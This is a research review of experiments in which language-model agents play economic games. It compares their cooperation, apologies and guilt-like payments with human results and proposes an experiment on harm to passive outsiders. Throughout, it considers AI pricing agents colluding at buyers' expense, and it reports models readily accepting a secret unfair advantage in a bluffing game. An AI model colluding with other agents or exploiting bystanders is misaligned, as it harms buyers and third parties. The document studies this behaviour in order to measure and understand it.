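| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
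| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

No model paid after both players had cooperated or after only its partner had defected. Only Mistral paid after both had defected, when the harm was equal and equal payments would cancel out. The other three paid only when they alone had defected, which is when a guilty person would pay.

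A dislike of being ahead would lead to the same payments as guilt. Gemini paid an average of 5 points, exactly the amount that makes the two penalties equal, and it wrote in one message that it was sharing the penalty equally. To separate the two motives, an experimenter could assign the penalties of 0 and 10 by lottery. A model that dislikes inequality should still pay, but guilt would give it no reason to, because it has done nothing wrong.

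The follow-up choices are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 and Gemini also cooperated consistently after mutual defection, when they had paid nothing, so the payment may have had little to do with their cooperation. Claude cooperated less often after paying than after an apology alone, but some of its messages called the defecting option the cooperative one, so it may have confused the labels. In the experiment without payments, Claude cooperated in 73 per cent of cases after apologising for exploiting its partner and in 41 per cent when it had not apologised. The models chose whether to apologise, so none of these comparisons shows that apologising changed what they did next. Ufeoshi and colleagues make no claim about remorse.

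All of these amends went to the partner. A seller that undercuts a cartel might apologise to the other seller without mentioning the buyers. An experiment on collusion would need an outsider whom the model could compensate after it and its partner had profited at her expense.

### Separating guilt from other explanations

Suppose a model cooperates less with another seller when cooperating makes a buyer lose 2 points. Guilt would explain this, but so would several other things.

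Developers train models to decline requests that look harmful, so a model may avoid a move that hurts a buyer because of this training rather than guilt. Declining usually means doing nothing, so an experimenter could test this explanation by making inaction harmful, for example by keeping prices high unless the agent lowers them. A model that cares about the buyer's loss should lower the price, while one that only avoids harmful actions could leave it high. A model motivated by guilt should also respond to the size of the loss, whereas a trained refusal may depend only on whether the prompt mentions harm.

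The large swings Zeng and Rudzicz found when they reworded an offer look like trained refusal. Training a model to have a motive can also change what it refuses. After Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on economic games, it better resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards and refused fewer harmless requests. A fine-tuned model that avoids harming buyers may therefore have acquired a different threshold for refusing rather than a new concern for them.

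A model may be imitating text about fairness, writing and choosing what people usually write and choose when someone gets hurt. This is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from guilt, because a guilt-like process in a language model would presumably come from the same texts. But researchers can test whether the model responds to the losses or to the wording. One prompt could call the harmful move fair and the harmless one greedy, and another could swap the labels but keep the points the same. A model that responds to the losses should make the same choice both times.

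A more specific test is to tell the sellers that the buyer already expects her 2-point loss. If they cooperate more than when she expects no loss, guilt about disappointing her could explain the difference, but a refusal triggered by the mention of harm could not. Imitation could also explain it, because people write more sympathetically about victims who were taken by surprise. The prompt should therefore state the expectation as a plain number among the other facts.

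The prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game appear in many textbooks, so models may recognise them, and Ross and colleagues say they cannot rule out memorised answers. Researchers can test for this by keeping the story and changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong. De Melo and colleagues did this with a "harmony game", in which cooperating gives the higher payoff whatever the partner does. The reasoning models always cooperated, but the older ones did so only about 60 per cent of the time. The older models may not have followed the payoffs closely, and their response to faces may have been partly a response to tone. In a game with an outsider, the equivalent change is to let her gain 2 points when the sellers cooperate. A model that had held back from cooperating out of guilt should then stop holding back, while a model repeating a memorised answer would give the same answer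 as before.

Obedience to the prompt may explain why a model told to maximise its own points harms a buyer, or why one told to be fair spares her. To test this, an experimenter could run the same series of buyer losses under prompts that set no goal, tell the model to earn points or tell it to protect the buyer. If guilt matters, larger losses should reduce cooperation even when the prompt sets no goal, and a large enough loss should make the model give up some of its own points despite being told to maximise them. If the model's choices change only with the goal, obedience is the better explanation.

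Models seem to differ in how far they obey the prompt. GPT-4o still cooperated at a high rate when Lu and colleagues described it in the prompt as purely self-interested. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost entirely stopped making pointless contributions once the prompt said that only its own payoff mattered. A result that rules out obedience as the explanation for one model's behavior may therefore not hold for another model.

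## Comparing model players with human participants, 2023 to 2026

The simplest way to learn whether human results on outsiders hold for language models would be to repeat one of the human experiments with models as the insiders. Searches of preprints and the web in October 2026 found no repeat of the Bonn or Stavanger study with models, and no new experiment in which two language-model agents play a prisoner's dilemma and their cooperation takes points from a passive outsider. The searches may have missed such a study.

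The closest design makes the model an onlooker instead of an insider. In one game in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, three participants start with 100 points each, and the model is told that participant C makes no decisions. The model can give up 6 points to remove 30 from participant B. Such games, called third-party punishment, measure how many points an onlooker will give up to punish someone for treating another person badly. An onlooker has no partner to let down and earns nothing from the harm, so the game leaves out the conflict that an insider faces.

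Researchers have compared models with people in games without an outsider, and these comparisons show which kinds of human result tend to carry over.

### What it means for a result to transfer

In Düsseldorf, harm to a third person lowered cooperation among human participants from 52 to 38 per cent. If the same harm made a language model cooperate less, its behaviour would change in the same direction. It would also match the result for beginners in Stavanger but contradict the result for experienced players, so whether the model behaves like people depends on which human result is used for comparison.

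Testing whether a change in conditions shifts cooperation in the same direction for people and models requires observing both groups under at least two shared conditions. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reports both groups' cooperation in each treatment of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so readers can compare how cooperation changes between treatments as well as its level in each.

Whether an effect transfers in size is a stricter test, and the result depends on how the effect is measured. A fall in cooperation from 52 to 38 per cent is a drop of 14 percentage points, or a 43 per cent drop in the odds of cooperating. For a model that cooperates 90 per cent of the time when nobody gets hurt, the same proportional drop in odds would lower cooperation by only 6 points, to 84 per cent. Few models start at the human baseline, so researchers should choose the measure before they see the data.

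Two populations can have the same average cooperation rate but differ in spread. An average of 38 per cent could mean that every player cooperates 38 per cent of the time, or that 38 per cent of players always cooperate and the rest never do.

A result transfers in motive if people and models act for the same reason. Insiders in Bonn may have cooperated less because they didn't want to profit at the outsider's expense, while a model may cooperate less because it was trained to avoid moves that a prompt describes as harmful. The two falls in cooperation could look identical until an experimenter changed the size of the outsider's loss or the wording of the prompt.

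Many researchers instead ask whether a model can simulate people. They tell the model to answer as a human participant would, or describe a particular person for it to imitate. A model could do this well and still choose differently from people when it plays without a role. Success at simulating people therefore doesn't show that human experiments predict how an agent would set real prices.

### Direction and size

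In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) had copies of GPT-4o mini play one-round public goods games and compared their play with three published human results. The figures are shares of each player's starting money.

| Change to the game | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Name is "Teamwork Game" instead of "Taxation Game" | 60% instead of 40% | Above 60% instead of below 40% |
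| Others learn each contribution | 6 points more | About 60% instead of 35% |
| A player with $80 has poorer partners instead of equally rich ones | Gives less | About 44% instead of 63% |

All three changes shifted the behavior of people and models in the same direction. Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that the model gets the direction of an effect right but often exaggerates its size.

The gap between the models' 25-point effect and the human effect of 6 points is weaker evidence of exaggeration than it appears, because the researchers ran only five games with visible contributions and five without. Their reported test statistic implies a margin of error of about 22 points, so the data are still compatible with an effect as small as the human one. The true margin is probably wider, because the test treats the four agents in each game as independent even though they could influence one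 another.

The visible version also let later agents hear earlier contributions before choosing their own, because agents took turns and announced their contributions in the room where the others were waiting. Some of the 25 points may therefore come from later agents following earlier ones, rather than from their own contributions being public.

To check whether the model was only repeating published results, the researchers borrowed sentences from an experiment on a different game. Agents that read phrases such as "we are family" contributed about 65 per cent, while those that read phrases such as "I want to profit" contributed about 30 per cent. In another test, the effect of the game's name faded over five rounds, as the researchers had predicted from human experiments on price competition. Contributions fell from 75 to 55 per cent when the game was called "Teamwork" and rose from 30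 to 45 per cent when it was called "Taxation". But agents given different names for the game played in the same groups, so their contributions may have converged because they were reacting to each other.

An outsider's loss, like a game's name, reaches the model only as text in the prompt. If models overreact to the name, they may also overreact to a sentence about the loss, and cooperation could fall by more than the 14 points seen in Düsseldorf. This is a guess based on one small, older model.

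In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) tested five small open models using the payoffs from a 100-round human experiment (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). People in that experiment cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5 per cent when partners changed. None of the models showed a comparable fall. Gemma 7B had the largest, from 93 to 88 per cent, and Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions. Phi Mini did not match even the direction of the human result, as its cooperation rose from 28 to 50 per cent when partners changed.

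Phi's rate of 28 per cent with a permanent partner is almost the same as people's rate with changing partners. Comparing the averages without checking the conditions would therefore misleadingly suggest a good match.

The study has serious weaknesses. Each model seems to have played one 100-round game per version, and Gao and Raffo report no significance tests. In the version with changing partners, the prompt said that partners would change, but the model actually played against an agent without memory. The prompt for the other version told the model both that it was a human with limited ability to calculate and that it should choose only to maximise its points. Better models and prompts might do better. Still, the human data showed a very large difference between permanent and changing partners, and we have little reason to expect a model that does not show this difference to reproduce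 something as delicate as the reversal in Stavanger.

In *Homo-Silicus*, an earlier comparison, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024) repeated a human prisoner's dilemma experiment with ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, varying the size of the stakes. Their subtitle calls the models "Not (Yet) a Good Imitator of Homo Sapiens or Homo Economicus", meaning that the models played neither like people nor like purely self-interested players. Stakes are awkward to test on a language model because a larger payoff changes only a number in the prompt.

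Such comparisons work best when people and models receive the same materials. *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments* (Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels, 2024) describes alter_ego, software designed for this purpose. It lets researchers run experiments between language models, or add models to experiments built in oTree, a program that economists use to run games with human participants. The paper illustrates the software with prisoner's dilemmas that present the same game in different words. Christoph Engel also co-wrote the Bonn study, and alter_ego could run that study's game with models as insiders.

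An experiment could also pair a person with a model, as Akata and colleagues did in some of their repeated games. Mixed pairs matter for collusion because a company's pricing agent may face a rival whose prices are set by a human manager. An experiment with two models cannot show whether the manager would feel the same obligation towards a program as towards a person, or whether the program would treat the manager as it treats a copy of itself.

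### The same average from different players

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people at several levels. The human benchmark was a large prisoner's dilemma on a network, in which each player chose one move per round and played it against all her neighbours. A cooperator earned 7 from each cooperating neighbour and a defector earned 10. Neither earned anything from a defecting neighbour, so cooperating reduced a player's earnings only if at least one neighbour cooperated.

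The researchers rebuilt two of the human networks. One was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. They also ran versions in which each player's neighbours changed every round. In the prompts, they labelled the moves GREEN and BROWN to make it harder for the models to recognise the game.

The nine open models differed greatly in how much they cooperated. Llama 4 came closest to the human average on the lattice, so the researchers used it for the rest of the work. The table gives average cooperation, followed by the standard deviation across players, which measures how much individuals differed.

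| Network | Neighbours | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | Fixed | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Lattice | Changing | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven | Fixed | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Uneven | Changing | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The average cooperation rates of people and Llama 4 are fairly close, and in both groups cooperation fell early and then levelled off. But the researchers had chosen Llama 4 because it matched one of these averages, so its match on the lattice is partly a result of that choice. The effect of changing neighbours is a better test, and the model matched the direction of the human effect on one of the two networks. When their neighbours changed, people cooperated about 8 points less on both networks, while Llama 4 cooperated 5 points less on the lattice and 5 points more on the uneven network.

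Copies of Llama 4 differed far less from one another in how often they cooperated than people did, except on the uneven network with fixed neighbours. A standard deviation of 7 points is close to what chance alone would produce. If identical players each cooperated with a probability of 29 per cent, their cooperation rates over 50 rounds would have a standard deviation of about 6 points. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared the model with simulated players who all had the same fixed probability of cooperating. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, the simulated players matched the human distribution more closely than Llama 4 did, though the comparison somewhat favoured them because the researchers had set their probability to the human average.

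People and Llama 4 also followed different rules when choosing whether to cooperate. People responded to how many neighbours had just cooperated, and their response depended on whether they had cooperated themselves. Llama 4 also responded to its neighbours, but often more strongly, and after it had defected on the lattice, its neighbours' cooperation affected its choices in the opposite direction from people's. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some measures closer to the human data but didn't correct these differences in the rules.

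Differences between individuals affect collusion. If one in five human sellers refuses to collude, 36 per cent of randomly formed pairs contain at least one who refuses, but no pair does if all sellers use copies of a model that colludes. An experiment with model players could therefore match the human average and still misjudge how often cartels form.

The lack of variety also limits which human results a single model could reproduce. In Amsterdam the fall in investment came from prosocial students, and in Düsseldorf the clearest fall came from women who were prone to guilt or shame. Copies of one model don't have lasting differences like these unless a prompt assigns them.

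### Predicting people in unfamiliar games

In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used prompts to make model players differ from one another. They wanted to know which facts about people help a model predict how others will play under rules it has no data on. One language model read records of earlier human experiments and rated each participant from 0 to 10 on traits such as how sharply they cut their contributions after others behaved badly. Another model received these ratings, with the evidence behind them, and played as that participant in a simulated game.

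To score the simulations, the researchers measured the distance D between the simulated and the human distribution of outcomes:

score = 100 × (D of an uninformed guess − D of the simulation) / (D of an uninformed guess − D of a second human sample).

A score of 0 is no better than the guess, and 100 is as good as running the experiment again with other people.

| Game | No profile | One trait | All traits |
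|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | −1.0 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Bargaining among three people | 40.5 | 77.5 | 53.1 |
| Choosing numbers for money | 12.2 | 73.5 | 70.8 |

These scores come from new participants playing under rules that the researchers had not used when they chose the traits. The public good test alone covered 250 games with 40 sets of rules. All three human datasets became public after the models' training data ended, so memorised results cannot explain the improvement from a single trait. Without a profile, the model did no better than the uninformed guess in the public good game, even though it had the full rules.

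General descriptions of people helped much less. Three ready-made collections of personas, based on surveys or demographic data, scored 18.6, −1.5 and −8.7 in the public good game. Traits learned from one type of game did not reliably improve predictions in another, and sometimes made them worse than using no profile.

The scores also overstate the simulations' accuracy in the number game. Na and colleagues pooled results across games with the same type of bonus, so a simulation could match the overall mix of choices even if it made those choices under the wrong payoffs.

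A good simulation of people in a game with an outsider would therefore probably need records of people facing outsiders. The trait that worked best in the public good game describes how someone reacts when fellow insiders let her down, but not what she does when her cooperation harms a bystander. The individual choices from the Bonn, Düsseldorf and Stavanger studies would be the obvious data to use, although the models may already have been trained on the published reports.

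### What models have faced so far

The table lists the main human findings on outsiders and the nearest experiment with language models.

| Human finding | Where | With models | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation falls when it harms a passive outsider | Bonn, Düsseldorf | Not found | Onlookers who can punish |
| It falls further as the loss grows | Bonn | Not found | None |
| Pessimism about the partner explains little of the fall | Bonn, Düsseldorf | Not found | Beliefs measured without an outsider |
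| Experienced players cooperate more when it costs an organisation | Stavanger | Not found | Repeated price-setting, with no harmless version |
| Insiders spare outsiders in the same room but not elsewhere | Delaney and Jacobson | Not found | None |
| Insiders care about their standing relative to outsiders | Engel and Rockenbach | Not found | None |
| People invest less in their team when this hurts another team | Amsterdam | Partly | Offers of an unfair advantage over rivals |
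| The fall comes mainly from prosocial people | Amsterdam | Not found | None |
| Guilt-prone or shame-prone women hold back more | Düsseldorf | Not found | None |
| People treat a stranger better when they cannot avoid knowing the harm | 20 countries | Partly | Business dilemmas that state the harm |

No row in the table is marked "tested". The closest comparison to the Amsterdam result is Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment, in which most models accepted a secret tool as readily when it was labelled unfair in the offer as when it wasn't. The human result does not hold for those models, even in direction, though they were accepting a tool in a bluffing game, whereas the students were giving up real money.

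Researchers have also set teams of language-model agents against each other in a prisoner's dilemma tournament. Competition between teams, combined with repeated interactions within them, substantially raised cooperation, including in one-off encounters. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the lower investment found in the Amsterdam experiment, because the tournament added competition, while the Amsterdam experiment changed whether cooperation hurt the rivals.

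The models behaved better in the moral contexts of Backmann and colleagues' business dilemmas, which agrees in direction with the 20-country experiment. But those contexts introduced a new story as well as the harm, whereas the people in the 20 countries differed only in what they knew. An experimenter could match the 20-country experiment more closely by offering an agent free information about what the buyers lose and counting how often the agent declines it.

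### The missing experiment

The experiment needs a game in which only the outsider's loss changes. In the version proposed here, two insiders earn 10 points each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 13 and the other earns 0. Cooperating therefore always lowers an insider's own payoff by 3 points and raises the partner's by 10. *Coopshift* (2026), which uses a three-player game, likewise fixes how much a player gives up by cooperating and varies what the others receive, so a change in cooperation cannot come from a change in the player's own incentive.

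Two passive people watch, each with 24 points. Nothing happens to them in the basic condition, but in the others one of them can lose 6 points. The last five columns show how cooperation should change from the basic condition for insiders with different motives.

| Condition | Self-interest | Efficiency | Inequity aversion | Reluctance to harm | Excuse to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss: one person loses 6 if both insiders cooperate | Same | Less | More | Less | Less |
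| Transfer: the other passive person receives those 6 points | Same | Same | Same | Less | Less |
| Reversed loss: one person loses 6 if both insiders defect | Same | More | Less | More | Same |

The transfer condition is the most informative. It leaves the total payoff unchanged, so a concern for efficiency would not change cooperation. In the basic condition, each of the two passive people is 14 points ahead of a cooperating insider. After the transfer, one is 8 points ahead and the other 20. The total is still 28, so Fehr and Schmidt's formula also predicts no effect. If cooperation still falls, neither a concern for efficiency nor an insider's dislike of being behind can be the cause. An insider might dislike the new gap between the two passive people, which the formula leaves out, but that would be a different motive from disliking her own position.

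When cooperation imposes a plain loss, concern for efficiency and inequity aversion have opposite effects. An insider who knows that her partner will cooperate needs an efficiency weight of 0.3 to cooperate herself in the basic condition, and 0.75 when one person loses 6. The loss makes cooperation more attractive to an inequity-averse insider, as it does whenever the outsider is richer.

In the reversed condition, an insider loses 3 points by sparing the passive person, so the experimenter can distinguish concern for that person from an excuse to defect. The experimenter should also add a group without passive people, because in some human experiments the presence of outsiders alone seemed to affect how people played.

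To separate concern for the passive person from a trained refusal, the experimenter could set that person's loss at 1, 6 or 12 points and see whether the model's response grows with the loss. Even the largest loss leaves the passive person with more points than a cooperating insider.

The same payoffs work in a repeated game with a continuation probability of 0.75, as in Stavanger. Self-interested insiders can sustain cooperation if this probability is at least 0.3. For an insider who gives the outsider's loss of 6 points a weight w, the minimum probability is (3 + 6w)/10, which reaches 0.75 only when w is 0.75. If an insider gives up 6 points by cooperating instead of 3, the minimum reaches 0.75 at a weight of 0.25, so the experiment can detect weaker concern for the outsider.

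The reversal in Stavanger appeared after about ten matches, so each agent should play around 30 matches with changing partners and see its earlier matches in the prompt. Agents in the group without harm to outsiders need histories of the same length, because long histories alone lowered cooperation in *The Memory Curse*.

To measure a model's beliefs, researchers should give fresh copies of it the same prompt after each move, but ask them questions instead of having them choose. The copies should say how many of ten partners would cooperate, how many points the passive person expects to lose, and who ends up worse off if both insiders cooperate. Using separate copies keeps the questions from influencing the moves, as questions about feelings influenced them in *Outraged AI*. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* had GPT-4o state its beliefs as well as its moves in both roles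 of several games, though none of these games included an outsider.

If cooperation falls while expectations about the partner stay the same, the result resembles the one from Bonn. To separate guilt about disappointing the passive person from guilt about harming her, some prompts should also state that she already expects to lose 6 points.

A model's training data may include the finding that harm to outsiders reduces cooperation, and may also include the 2012 version of Engel and Zhurakhovska's preprint, which reported the opposite. One set of prompts should therefore closely follow the Bonn instructions and payoffs, and others should use new words, new numbers and a different story. If cooperation falls only with the prompts that closely follow the Bonn study, memorisation is the likely reason. All prompts should leave out any instruction to maximise points, except for one extra set that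 includes it for comparison.

Rewording a prompt can introduce new errors. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reused prisoner's dilemma prompts in five languages. The Arabic and Chinese versions listed the payoffs as penalties but told the agents to maximise a reward. The researchers left the prompts unchanged and treated each language as a separate stimulus. An experiment on harm to outsiders should likewise report the results for each wording separately before averaging them.

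The model players should come from several developers, and each should play against copies of itself and against the others. Including an altered model would also help. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested versions of Llama whose alignment training others had modified, and these cooperated at different rates from the originals. If the response to harm disappeared in such a version, trained refusal would be a more plausible explanation for that response.

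A pilot should set, separately for each model, how much the model gives up by cooperating, so that it cooperates in roughly half of its choices when nobody loses. This leaves room for its cooperation rate to rise or fall.

People should play the same game as the models at the same time, with the same screens and real money. Their choices would not be in any model's training data, as in the work of Na and colleagues. These choices would also show which human result the models' behaviour should match, since the existing human results come from different games.

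In a single-round game, each fresh call to a model counts as one observation. In a repeated game, the two players react to each other, so the whole game counts as one observation, however many rounds it lasts. If partners rotate, the whole group of players who meet counts as one observation, and Stavanger had only six such groups.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. With these numbers of runs, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting each human result at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

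| Fall in cooperation | Human result of that size | Runs needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 12.5% | Bonn, largest loss | About 20 |
| 55% to 35% | Stavanger, first move | About 95 |
| 52% to 38% | Düsseldorf | About 195 |

The language study ran 10,000 pairs in total, but only ten for each combination of model, language, assigned personality and payoff scale. Within one combination, ten pairs would be too few to detect most effects of the size found in human participants.

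Even 200 runs of one model with one prompt give a precise estimate only for that model and prompt. The strength of a claim about language models in general depends on how many different models were tested. Affonso's results suggest that models from the same developer tend to play alike, so testing several of them provides less evidence than testing the same number from different developers.
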